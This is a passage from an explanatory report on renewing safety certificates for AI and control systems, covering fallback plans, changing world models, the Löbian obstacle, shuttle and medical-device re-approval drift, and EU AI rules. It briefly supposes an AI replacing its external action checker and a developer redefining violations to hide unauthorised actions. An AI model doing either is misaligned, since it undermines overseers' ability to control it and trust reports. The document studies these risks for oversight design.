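*Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* proposes relaxing the limits of a controller that has no backup, so that it can keep finding plans. Once a large disturbance has pushed the system past its limits, the earlier guarantee is no longer useful, just as a low predicted chance of a puncture doesn't help a driver who already has a flat tyre.

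The method starts from the system's actual state. If no plan from there meets the limits, it enlarges them by a factor that a heavy penalty keeps as small as possible. Under certain conditions, the average factor returns to 1 (no relaxation) over time, but a particular system may need a large relaxation again at any time.

In one test, the system started at a corner of its permitted range, and the controller could not exceed the limit on its immediate input. The initial calculation gave at least a 99% chance that the state would be back within its limits at the third step. In all 1,000 simulated runs, the state was still outside them at that step. The plan allowed later inputs to exceed their limit, but the controller had to stay within it when it applied them.

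The controller can also keep the original limits and lower the guaranteed probability. People can then at least see how much protection they have lost. In the same test, the guaranteed probability was zero for the first two steps.

Relaxing the limit is sometimes sensible. In the water example, allowing a 3% risk for one week of repairs in state B is much better than going on to C. But that week's risk alone is three times a total budget of 1%. If the operators record the week as an ordinary renewal, anyone who adds up the weekly limits will underestimate the risk the town has faced.

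## When the world model or the AI system changes between certificates

With a terminal set, a system that can't get a new certificate can follow the rest of its old plan, but this helps only if that plan is still safe. The proofs so far assume it is, because they use the same world model, specification and system throughout. But renewal is also when engineers are most likely to add new data, tighten the requirements or install a new version of the AI. The old plan remains safe after some of these changes but not others.

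### When new data narrows the world model

Suppose engineers know only that the car's brakes can slow it by between 4 and 6 m/s². The verifier must use the lower figure, so it requires a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s. The driver then brakes fully for one second, and the car loses 5 m/s, give or take 0.2 m/s for wind and slope. The true deceleration must therefore be between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², which reduces the required gap at 20 m/s to 41.7 m.

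Every plan the verifier has already approved remains safe, because it was safe for any braking power from 4 to 6, which includes everything from 4.8 to 5.2. More generally, a plan that is safe under every possibility in $M$ is also safe under those in any subset $M' \subseteq M$. The old plan can still serve as a fallback, and the proof that the next check can succeed still holds.

Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, build a certification scheme on this fact. It extends the supervised controller from 2018 to linear systems with unknown constants, such as the stiffness of a spring, that lie within a known range. After each step, a program discards every value of the constants that could not have produced the movement it has just observed. If $\Theta_k$ is the set of values left after step $k$, then

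$$\Theta_k = \Theta_{k-1} \cap \{\theta : x_k - A(\theta)x_{k-1} - B(\theta)u_{k-1} \in W\}$$

Here $A(\theta)$ and $B(\theta)$ describe how the next state depends on the current state and the input, and $W$ is the set of possible disturbances. The program then searches for a plan as in the 2018 scheme, except that the plan must be safe for every remaining value of the constants.

The guarantee assumes that every set of estimates contains the true constants and that each new set lies inside the one before. Some statistical methods produce a new range that extends beyond the old one, in which case the program keeps the old range. Under these assumptions, the set of states from which a plan exists can grow but never shrink.

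Didier and colleagues ran 150-step simulations of chains of three and eight masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness. The table shows what share of all states within the limits had a certified plan starting from them.

| | 3 masses | 8 masses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 62% | 24% |
| After 150 steps of estimation | 75% | 48% |
| With a terminal set enlarged from earlier plans | 79% | 53% |

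For three masses, the 2018 method certified only 38% because it treats the unknown stiffness as an extra disturbance and never learns about it.

The scheme assumes that the constants do not change, but brakes wear. Suppose the true figure for the car has dropped to 4.7 m/s², and the next test gives 4.8 ± 0.2, a range of 4.6 to 5.0. The program combines this with the earlier range of 4.8 to 5.2 and gets 4.8 to 5.0, which is narrower but excludes the true value. The verifier would still pass a gap of 41.7 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 3 m/s. The program would not detect an inconsistency until the brakes had worn so far that the ranges no longer overlapped.

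Engineers can include gradual wear in the model. If the brakes can lose at most 0.1 m/s² a month, the program can widen its range of possible braking strengths by that much each month, and each plan can allow for the wear expected before the plan ends. Old plans then remain valid as long as the brakes wear no faster than that. However, the system must keep testing its brakes just to stop the range from growing.

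### When new observations remove safe states

New information can also reveal that the system is in danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle. It needs 40 m to stop, so it is in the viability kernel. Then its sensors detect ice that cuts its braking power to a quarter, and it needs 160 m. The car is now outside the kernel, although every certificate it held was correct under the model in use at the time. Its stored plan no longer works because it requires braking at 5 m/s², which the tyres can't achieve on ice.

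A stricter specification has the same effect. If a regulator halves a plant's pollution limit, a stored plan that met the old limit may violate the new one, and the plant may be unable to comply in time.

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, study robots whose map of safe places changes whenever their sensors report. "CBF" stands for control barrier function, which measures how far a system is from danger and limits how quickly a controller may use up that margin. Instead of relying on one fallback, their controller keeps a library of them, such as stopping, reversing or swerving in various directions. At each step it does the following:

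1. It simulates every fallback for a few seconds against the latest map and records the smallest margin each one leaves.
2. It discards any fallback that runs out of margin, or for which no available command would use up the margin slowly enough.
3. Of those that remain, it picks the fallback that leaves the widest range of permitted commands.
4. It applies the permitted command closest to what the main controller wanted.

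The robot doesn't usually carry out the fallback. The simulation only determines which commands the main controller may use.

If no fallback passes, the controller applies the command from the fallback that leaves the largest margin, even if that margin is negative. Kim and colleagues call this a best-effort response and do not claim that it keeps the robot safe. They also state that passing the check on the current map does not guarantee passing it on the next map.

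Stronger assumptions can restore that guarantee. Every fallback in the library must lead to a known terminal invariant set and have a margin that behaves as a valid control barrier function, and the robot must start with a positive margin. Each permitted command then keeps the chosen fallback's margin positive, so the same fallback is still available at the next step. But the proof also requires the dynamics and constraints to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover the changes that the method was designed for.

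Another theorem explains why a large library helps. Suppose some manoeuvre would keep the robot half a metre clear of every obstacle. If every possible manoeuvre has a counterpart in the library that always stays less than half a metre from it, then at least one fallback in the library is safe too. The controller does not check whether its library meets this condition.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with 100 trials each. In one, a hospital robot meets stretchers that fill the corridor and move faster than it can, so it has to slip into a side room. In another, a car finds black ice just before an obstacle. The other two involve drones among moving obstacles. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot crashed, ran out of permitted commands or ran out of time.

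| Task | Library, widest range of commands | Library, smallest change to the command | Best method with a single fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital corridor | 14 | 99 | 86 |
| Car on black ice | 0 | 34 | 14 |
| Drone in a warehouse | 0 | 82 | 68 |
| Drone, more realistic dynamics | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The single fallbacks had passed verification under the original conditions before the trials. Full braking was a valid backup for the car on a dry road. The four methods tested failed in 62 to 78 of the 100 trials on ice when braking was the only fallback. A terminal set verified under an old model can evidently fail as soon as the model changes.

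The third column shows the result of a different selection rule, which uses the same kind of library but chooses whichever option interferes least with the main controller. In the corridor, that meant driving on towards the stretchers until there was too little time to escape. This is the tendency described earlier for controllers to use up their margin. A rule that kept more options open avoided most of the failures here.

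In the warehouse, the drone also failed less often with more fallbacks, in 8 trials with four directions of escape, 5 with sixteen and none with sixty-four. Even so, no failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The tests on real machines consisted of only one three-minute run by a wheeled robot among three people and two drone flights among virtual obstacles. Both flights reached 11 waypoints and ended in a hover. For these runs, Kim and colleagues report the distances the machines kept, not failure rates.

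Designers can avoid some bad surprises by assuming the worst about whatever the system hasn't seen, as Pek and Althoff do with their imaginary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' view. A later observation can then only remove an imaginary danger, so it narrows the model and old plans stay valid. But a driver who allowed for ice on every road would have to keep 160 m from anything ahead when driving at 20 m/s. Designers also have to think of a danger, such as ice, before they can allow for it.

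### When the AI system is replaced or retrained

Whether a certificate stays valid when the AI changes depends on whether its proof makes assumptions about the AI. In the simulations by Didier and colleagues, the learning controller started with random settings and kept training throughout the run, so it was in effect a slightly different controller at every step. The certificates stayed valid because the program checked each command and plan without assuming anything about where they came from. Black-Box Simplex has the same advantage.

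Dalrymple and colleagues instead describe specifications that score a particular policy. A certificate for that policy lapses when engineers retrain the policy, because retraining can change its response to any input. Other parts of the certificate may carry over.

| Part of the certificate | After the AI system changes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim about how the AI will behave | Lapses |
| Specification | Still applies if it covers everything the new system can do |
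| World model | Reliable only for situations the new system's actions could lead to and the data cover |
| Proof that the fallback works | Still applies if the new system can't interfere with the fallback and hands over in time |
| Risk already taken | Counts in full towards any total limit |

A new policy can make the world model less reliable by going where the old policy didn't. This is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the model itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. A new system can also make the model less reliable by changing how people behave. For example,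 hospital staff who double-check a mediocre scheduling system may stop doing so when a better one replaces it.

Delgrange proposes verifying continuously while the system learns. He builds on safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of all the world models that fit the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it provably does at least as well as a baseline under every one of them. The warehouse robot would have to avoid the shortcut until the data ruled out every model that puts forklifts there.

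This rule for renewal is sensible, but it is mostly a research plan. Delgrange presents no experiments and acknowledges that existing versions need a great deal of data and do not scale to general environments. The rule also compares a new policy with the old one, so if the old policy was too dangerous, an improved one may be too.

### The Löbian obstacle

Engineers may eventually want an AI system to help decide whether its successor is safe, particularly if the successor is too complicated for people to assess. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles in a repeating pattern. The simplest version of this fails because of a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

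Let $S$ be a formal proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. An AI may act only when it has proved in $S$ that its action is safe, and it wants to start a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do. But it does know that if the successor takes some action $b$, then $S$ contains a proof that $b$ is safe. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, it needs one more step:

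$$\mathrm{Prov}_S(b \text{ is safe}) \;\to\; b \text{ is safe}$$

The step looks harmless, since it assumes only that $S$ doesn't prove falsehoods about safety. But *Löb's theorem* states that, for any sentence $A$,

$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } \mathrm{Prov}_S(A) \to A, \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A$$

So $S$ can establish the step only for actions that it can prove safe directly. The AI would have to work through its successor's actions one at a time, which defeats the purpose of delegating to it. When $A$ is a false statement such as $0 = 1$, the step is equivalent to the claim that $S$ is consistent, which a consistent $S$ can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

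The AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let $S_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $S_{n+1}$ be $S_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $S_n$ proves is true. An AI that reasons in $S_5$ can approve a successor that reasons in $S_4$, which can approve one that reasons in $S_3$. After five replacements, the AI reasons in $S_0$. Each successor can justify less than its predecessor, even if it is better at everything else.

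Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proves a related result that bears directly on renewal, although he does not discuss certificates. Suppose an AI has proved in $S$ that, for every $n$, $S$ can prove that window $n$ is safe. The AI may still be unable to conclude in $S$ that all the windows are safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some proof system could always draw this kind of conclusion, and Weaver shows that no consistent system of this type can.

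His counterexample uses the claim that the number $g$ does not encode a proof of $0 = 1$. For each $g$, $S$ can prove the claim, either because a mechanical check confirms it or because $S$ is inconsistent and can prove anything. This argument can be carried out in $S$, so $S$ can prove that, for every $g$, it can prove the claim. If $S$ could also prove that no number encodes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency. Within $S$, then, a proof that every renewal will succeed need not prove permanent safety, though people who trust $S$ can infer permanent safety from it.

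### Proposed repairs

Weaver's own repair adds the term *assertible* for statements that have, roughly, a perfect justification. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no rule that every assertible statement is true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The designers let the AI act when it has proved that "this action is safe" is assertible. If the axioms of $S$ are true, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

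This lets an AI act on the results of an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver finds the problem much harder when the successor acts for itself. His solution gives each agent one fewer level of assertibility than its predecessor. The countdown starts from a number with no definite value, so it never runs out. He admits this is nonstandard, and says the same of two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which the series goes on forever without falling below a set strength. He doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

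*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes a logic of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Its agents' knowledge is true and their beliefs are consistent, but they do not always know whether they know something. This may describe people realistically, but it helps less with formal certificates, because most systems for verifying software include ordinary arithmetic, and any proof system that does so still meets the conditions of Löb's theorem.

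Another option is to stop demanding proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties over time. Such an AI could accept a successor because the successor is very probably safe. A certificate that states a probability doesn't escape the obstacle this way if the verifier has to prove the probability in $S$.

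### Why a fixed proof checker avoids the obstacle

Renewal doesn't need any of these repairs if one AI never has to trust another's reasoning in general. Weaver points out that an AI can always ask its assistant for the complete proof and check it line by line. The small proof checker that Dalrymple and colleagues want would check the proof this way at every renewal. The same program would apply the same rules whichever AI system produced the proof, so every certificate would rest on the same assumptions about logic. People still have to believe that $S$ proves only truths, but they can settle this once, and hardly any mathematician doubts it for ordinary arithmetic.

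But the checker needs the actual proof. Weaver describes cases in which a short argument shows that a proof exists, although the proof itself is too long to write down. A checker that accepted the short argument instead would have to assume that $S$ is sound.

The obstacle can also return within a certificate's time window. If the AI's policy is to do whatever it can prove safe, certifying that policy requires proving that all such actions really are safe, which $S$ can't do in general. The designers could instead have an external program check each action as it comes up, but they would also have to keep the AI from replacing the checker. If a new system comes with its own checker, people have to examine that checker as carefully as the original.

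*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more basic objection, which is that agents that rely on proof have to assume probabilities for what they will observe and for how reliable their memories are. It argues that because these assumptions are arbitrary, the agents' proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. "Arbitrary" is too strong for a braking distance that engineers have measured many times, but for most systems a wrong world model is a more immediate danger than the problem posed by Löb's theorem.

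### What to check between two windows

Two certificates can both be true, yet the second may not apply when the first expires. Suppose Monday's certificate for the electricity grid guarantees that the batteries will be at least 30% full at midnight, and Tuesday's certificate applies only if they are at least 40% full. If they are 35% full, Tuesday's certificate does not apply, even though Monday's guarantee was met.

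The operators therefore have to measure the system's actual state and confirm that the new certificate covers it. If the battery meter can be wrong by three percentage points, the reading must be at least 43%. The state also includes things no meter shows, such as equipment wear and whether the staff could still run the grid by hand.

They also have to compare the assumptions behind the two certificates. If the new world model allows nothing that the old one excluded, and the specification is no stricter, the unused part of Monday's plan can still serve as a fallback. Otherwise somebody has to check it again. For example, Tuesday's model might add that a transmission line can fail in hot weather. If the stored plan imports power over that line, the grid needs a different fallback before Monday's certificate runs out. If the specification has become looser, every old plan will still pass,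 but people need to know they have less protection.

Finally, the operators must confirm the *identity* of both the system and its fallback, meaning that each is the version the verifier examined. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files will show whether anyone has changed the model, but this may not be enough for an AI agent, whose behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored memory.

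This can limit how often anyone can update the system. In the earlier hospital example, verification starts on day 13 for a certificate that runs from day 30 to day 60. If the certificate covers one particular version, that version must stay unchanged for 47 days, although the hospitals could switch to another verified version at each renewal. A supplier that replaced its model every two weeks and withdrew the old one could never supply a certified system, because each version would disappear before its certificate came into force. The hospitals would need a supplier that keeps old versions running, or a certificate for an external filter that works with any version.

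## Periodic re-approval in practice: shuttle flights, medical devices and frontier AI

Operators who compare each new certificate only with the previous one can approve a large loss of safety in small steps. Suppose every approval tolerates 5% more risk than the one before it. After twenty approvals, the tolerated risk has grown by a factor of

$$1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$$

The risk per window has grown from 0.1% to 0.27%, and after a hundred approvals it would be about 13%. The earlier calculations added up a constant risk per window, but here that risk also grows.

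This can happen without anyone intending it, because small increases in the failure rate are hard to detect. Suppose a system fails in 1% of its test runs and its successor fails in 1.05%. Testers would need more than 600,000 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the failure rate grows by the same proportion twenty times, it reaches about 2.7%, and a comparison with the original system needs only about 1,000 runs of each. Testers who compare each system only with its immediate predecessor will probably miss a decline that a comparison with the first version would reveal with far fewer runs.

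### O-ring damage on the space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. This was the programme's 25th flight, and NASA had approved each one separately in a Flight Readiness Review, in effect renewing the programme's approval one flight at a time. For the boosters, the review began with the contractor, Morton Thiokol, and went up through three levels of NASA management.

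The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the failure to the 1970s. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them. The designers had also expected pressure to close the joint, but in a 1977 test it bent the joint open and loosened the grip on the rings. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected in writing, and in 1979 they called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the measurements, and a NASA committee judged the certification satisfactory in 1980.

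The original standard was therefore no damage at all. The table shows what happened to it.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What the reviewers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | First erosion of an O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not discuss it when they approved the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted erosion, which they expected to reach 0.090 inches at most |
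| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed primary rings and heated a backup ring | Accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded by 0.032 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it flight by flight |

Thiokol had calculated the limit of 0.090 inches. It seemed safe because a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had still held pressure in the laboratory, a margin of only about 5%. A manager at Marshall later told the Rogers Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, but he was comparing the worst erosion seen in this type of joint with a later, more favourable test. He agreed when a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flight had gone up as experience of erosion went up.

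A written programme rule also required most flight systems to survive the failure of a part. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the pressure in the booster had reached 40% of its maximum, and it reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. The joint no longer met the rule, so NASA waived the rule for it in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who had signed it denied this.

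Two years later the reviewers were still relying on the backup ring. After the damage of January 1985, Thiokol produced a detailed analysis. In the 18-page version for one of the intermediate reviews, Thiokol warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The version that reached the top level of NASA was one page long and did not mention temperature. It described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review of an earlier flight in support. The earlier approval was thus used as evidence for the next one, even though NASA had officially withdrawn one of the main assumptions behind it.

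In April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal and eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. The manager explained to the commission that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed. In the language of certificates, the monitor had detected a type of failure that the world model left out. NASA's procedures for a launch constraint required engineers to solve the problem, or show that it would not recur, before the next flight, but the manager waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Five days before Challenger's launch, somebody marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system, so the constraint did not come up at Challenger's review. Two managers later called the closure a mistake.

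Thiokol and NASA blamed the April failure on a leak test at too low a pressure. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings from the hot gas could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas shot through the holes onto the rings. As the test pressure for the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew of this effect and accepted it to be sure that the joint passed its test.

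The theory of renewal easily misses this problem because the proofs described earlier treat a check as something that observes the system without changing it. Here the check damaged the protection around the part it was checking, and each passed test made erosion on the next flight more likely.

### Conditions that no earlier flight had covered

Experience can justify another flight only under conditions similar to those of earlier flights. Before the Challenger accident, no shuttle had launched with its booster joints colder than 53°F. On the morning of the accident, they were at about 31°F.

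In 1985, Thiokol ran bench tests to see whether an O-ring would stay in contact with a metal surface as the surface moved away. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the seal had to form within a fraction of a second.

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three incidents in the twenty flights at 66°F or above. Reviewers had checked each time whether the latest damage fell within past experience, so nobody had needed to look at all the flights together.

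### What a run of successes proves

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he describes how the criteria for certifying flights gradually became less strict because officials treated a risk that had done no harm last time as safe to take again. He compares this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

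All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had returned safely. If every flight had carried a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 79%. Even with a 12% risk per flight, such a run would have happened about one time in twenty. The record therefore could not show whether the risk was roughly 1 in 100, as the working engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68.

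The eroded rings did contain information, but officials mistook evidence of danger for reassurance. They said that erosion to a third of a ring's radius left a safety factor of three, because a ring failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep. Feynman compares this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers meant the beam not to crack at all. The formula that predicted the erosion was also much less certain than its users assumed. Engineers had fitted it to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

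A safety standard can also loosen when people redefine failure. Under the original rule for the shuttle's main engines, a part could run for a given time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. But when engineers found cracks in blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, without the factor of two. Two turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Defenders of the new limit cited another turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and argued that the limit was cautious because it was below half that time, or 1,900 seconds.

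NASA then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, of which there had been none. Feynman accepts that this might be reasonable if cracks always grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, but he doubts that anyone knew this well enough. An AI developer could do the same by counting an unauthorised action as a violation only if it causes damage. Every later certificate could be true, but the number of recorded violations would fall as soon as the definition changed, even if the system behaved as before.

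### Why the reviews did not stop the flights

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct by managers who knew the danger and hid it. She calls the process behind it the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept as normal what they once treated as a warning.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a first decision to fly with damage sets a precedent. If the flight succeeds, the next decision starts from that precedent. The warnings were also mixed. Several flights without damage might follow a damaged one, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. Newcomers learned the accepted reasoning as part of the job.

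NASA designed the four levels of review to be adversarial, but they did not break this pattern because every level depended on the project's own engineers for information. Vaughan calls the effect *structural secrecy*. Information can fail to reach the people at the top without anyone concealing it, if they see only a summary written by people who already believe the problem is under control. NASA's safety staff provided little independent check. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

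The reviews did some good. NASA halted flights to repair obviously dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the reviews failed on a problem that got worse slowly and unevenly, and a series of AI certificates would be most likely to miss that kind of problem too.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes almost the same history. The original design did not allow for foam strikes, but they happened on flight after flight, and engineers added each worse case to an experience base that stretched like an "elastic waistband". In October 2002 the largest piece yet from that part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this strike a lower priority than earlier ones and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's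 flight.

*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this comparison, so the chapter is not independent confirmation of her theory. The facts about the foam do not depend on her account, though, and they fit the theory well.

The same chapter objects to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. A player knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and each decision seemed correct. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board is right that this matters for how harshly we judge them, but it goes too far in saying that the comparison is possible only in hindsight. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that the joint could fail and kill a crew. In October a colleague began a report on the work to fix it with "HELP!" By December that colleague believed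 Thiokol should ship no more boosters until somebody solved the problem, although he admitted he had not told the right people.

Reforms after Challenger did not last. The commission had asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. Vaughan reports that the new office never got that authority, and that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA hired more safety staff at first, then cut them again when budgets fell. The growing number of successful flights made the cuts easier to defend.

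### A part of the shuttle that did not drift

Feynman found that one part of the programme, the flight software, had kept its standards. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the complete system. A separate group, which treated the programmers as adversaries, then tested the software again as if it were a customer. This group had found only about six errors, and everyone treated each one as seriously as a failure in flight and looked for its origin.

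The software group's testing differed from the handling of the O-rings in two ways that matter for renewal. The group tested every changed program against what it was supposed to do, so the previous version's success did not count in its favour. The group also treated an error during testing as bad news even though it had harmed nobody, whereas O-ring damage counted as good news if no disaster followed.

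Software is easier to test repeatedly than a booster joint because testers can run it thousands of times without a launch, while a joint gives an informative result only when somebody fires a booster. AI systems fall somewhere in between, since developers can test a model repeatedly but can't easily reproduce a year of its use in a hospital or a company. Managers had recently suggested cutting back even the software group's expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, and Feynman urged NASA to refuse.

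He also attributes the pressure to the launch schedule. Engineers often can't work fast enough to meet the original criteria, so people change the criteria to get flights certified in time. If an AI system has to stop whenever its certificate lapses, every expiry date will create the same pressure. A formal proof checker would apply the same rules at every renewal, but the people who write the specification and the world model could still relax them just before the deadline.

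### Medical devices and the predecessor rule

NASA's reviewers gradually came to judge each flight by comparing it with the previous one. American law makes this kind of comparison the official test for medical devices. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must have data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

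The predicate may itself have reached the market this way, and so may its own predicate. Such a chain can go back to devices sold before the law on medical devices changed in 1976. Their makers had never had to prove to the FDA that the devices were safe.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the earlier devices used to support clearance of DePuy's ASR XL, an implant in which a large metal ball moves inside a metal cup. DePuy did not have to test it in a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. The earlier devices numbered in the dozens and went back more than five decades, to metal-on-metal hips that predated the 1976 law. Surgeons had largely given up those early hips in favour of metal on plastic.

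DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after selling about 93,000 worldwide. British registry data showed that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

The hip implant shows a kind of drift that the 5% calculation leaves out. A new device may cite several predicates for different features, so each feature can resemble something that worked even though the combination is new. The last device in a chain can differ greatly from the first even if every comparison was careful, because a device that resembles its predicate need not resemble that predicate's own predicates. But one family tree can't show how often this happens, and the researchers picked this one because the implant had failed.

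AI devices have similar chains of predicates. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a predicate without any AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. They considered this a safety concern, but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. Recalls are a crude measure, since a program that misses slightly more tumours than its predecessor may never be recalled. But the study gives no evidence that these chains have led to a disaster like the ASR hip.

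The case for the 510(k) route is that years of use provide better evidence about a device than a short trial of a new one, and that a full review of every small improvement would keep improvements from patients. The FDA can also ask for clinical data when it has doubts. These are good reasons to consider the predecessor, but they depend on someone having checked how it performed in patients.

In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that a test of equivalence could not be turned into a test of safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing the system. The FDA kept the system but changed parts of it. Since 2016, makers of metal-on-metal total hips have had to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness instead of citing a predicate. In 2018 the FDA announced that it wanted manufacturers to use newer predicates, because almost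 a fifth of clearances relied on one more than ten years old. Manufacturers of some well-understood types of device can also now choose to meet published performance criteria instead of comparing their products directly with a predicate.

Newer predicates raise the standard if devices are improving, but they make the decline harder to see if devices are getting slightly worse. Published performance criteria avoid this problem as long as the FDA does not keep adjusting them to match what manufacturers have recently achieved.

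### The baseline in rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to a time-limited certificate. Under Article 44, as adopted in 2024, the certificates that independent assessors issue for high-risk AI systems last at most five years for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, and at most four years for the Act's separate list of sensitive uses. The provider can apply for an extension, which requires a new assessment. If an assessor finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, the assessor must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

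This design resists drift better than the 510(k) route because each assessment applies the requirements of the Act rather than the standard of the previous system. But for most of the sensitive uses on the list, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems and need no certificate. Article 44 also doesn't require a working fallback when a certificate ends.

A provider must have a system assessed again after a *substantial modification*. Changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, so the system can keep learning within agreed limits. Small changes could still add up to a large one unless somebody measures the total change from the version the assessor examined.

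The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help their developers comply with the Act. Developers that sign the code must assess a model's most serious risks before release, and release the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must then update their report on the model when circumstances change, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

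The code reduces some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not expect that the new model could cause serious harm in a materially different way, must know of no difference between the models that would increase the risk, and must find that the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error.

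This looks like the 510(k) rule, but the code limits how long a chain can grow. Unless it was already on the market when the code came out, a reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself, so a developer can't cite one that qualified only by resemblance. The exception for older models is weaker, for the same reason as the exception for devices from before 1976.

Another way to prevent a chain is to measure changes from the last full assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. One trigger was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Three successive releases that each raised effective compute by 60% would together have reached the trigger,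 since $1.6^3$ is about 4.1, though none would have alone.

| Regime | What reviewers assess | When | Baseline | What follows refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
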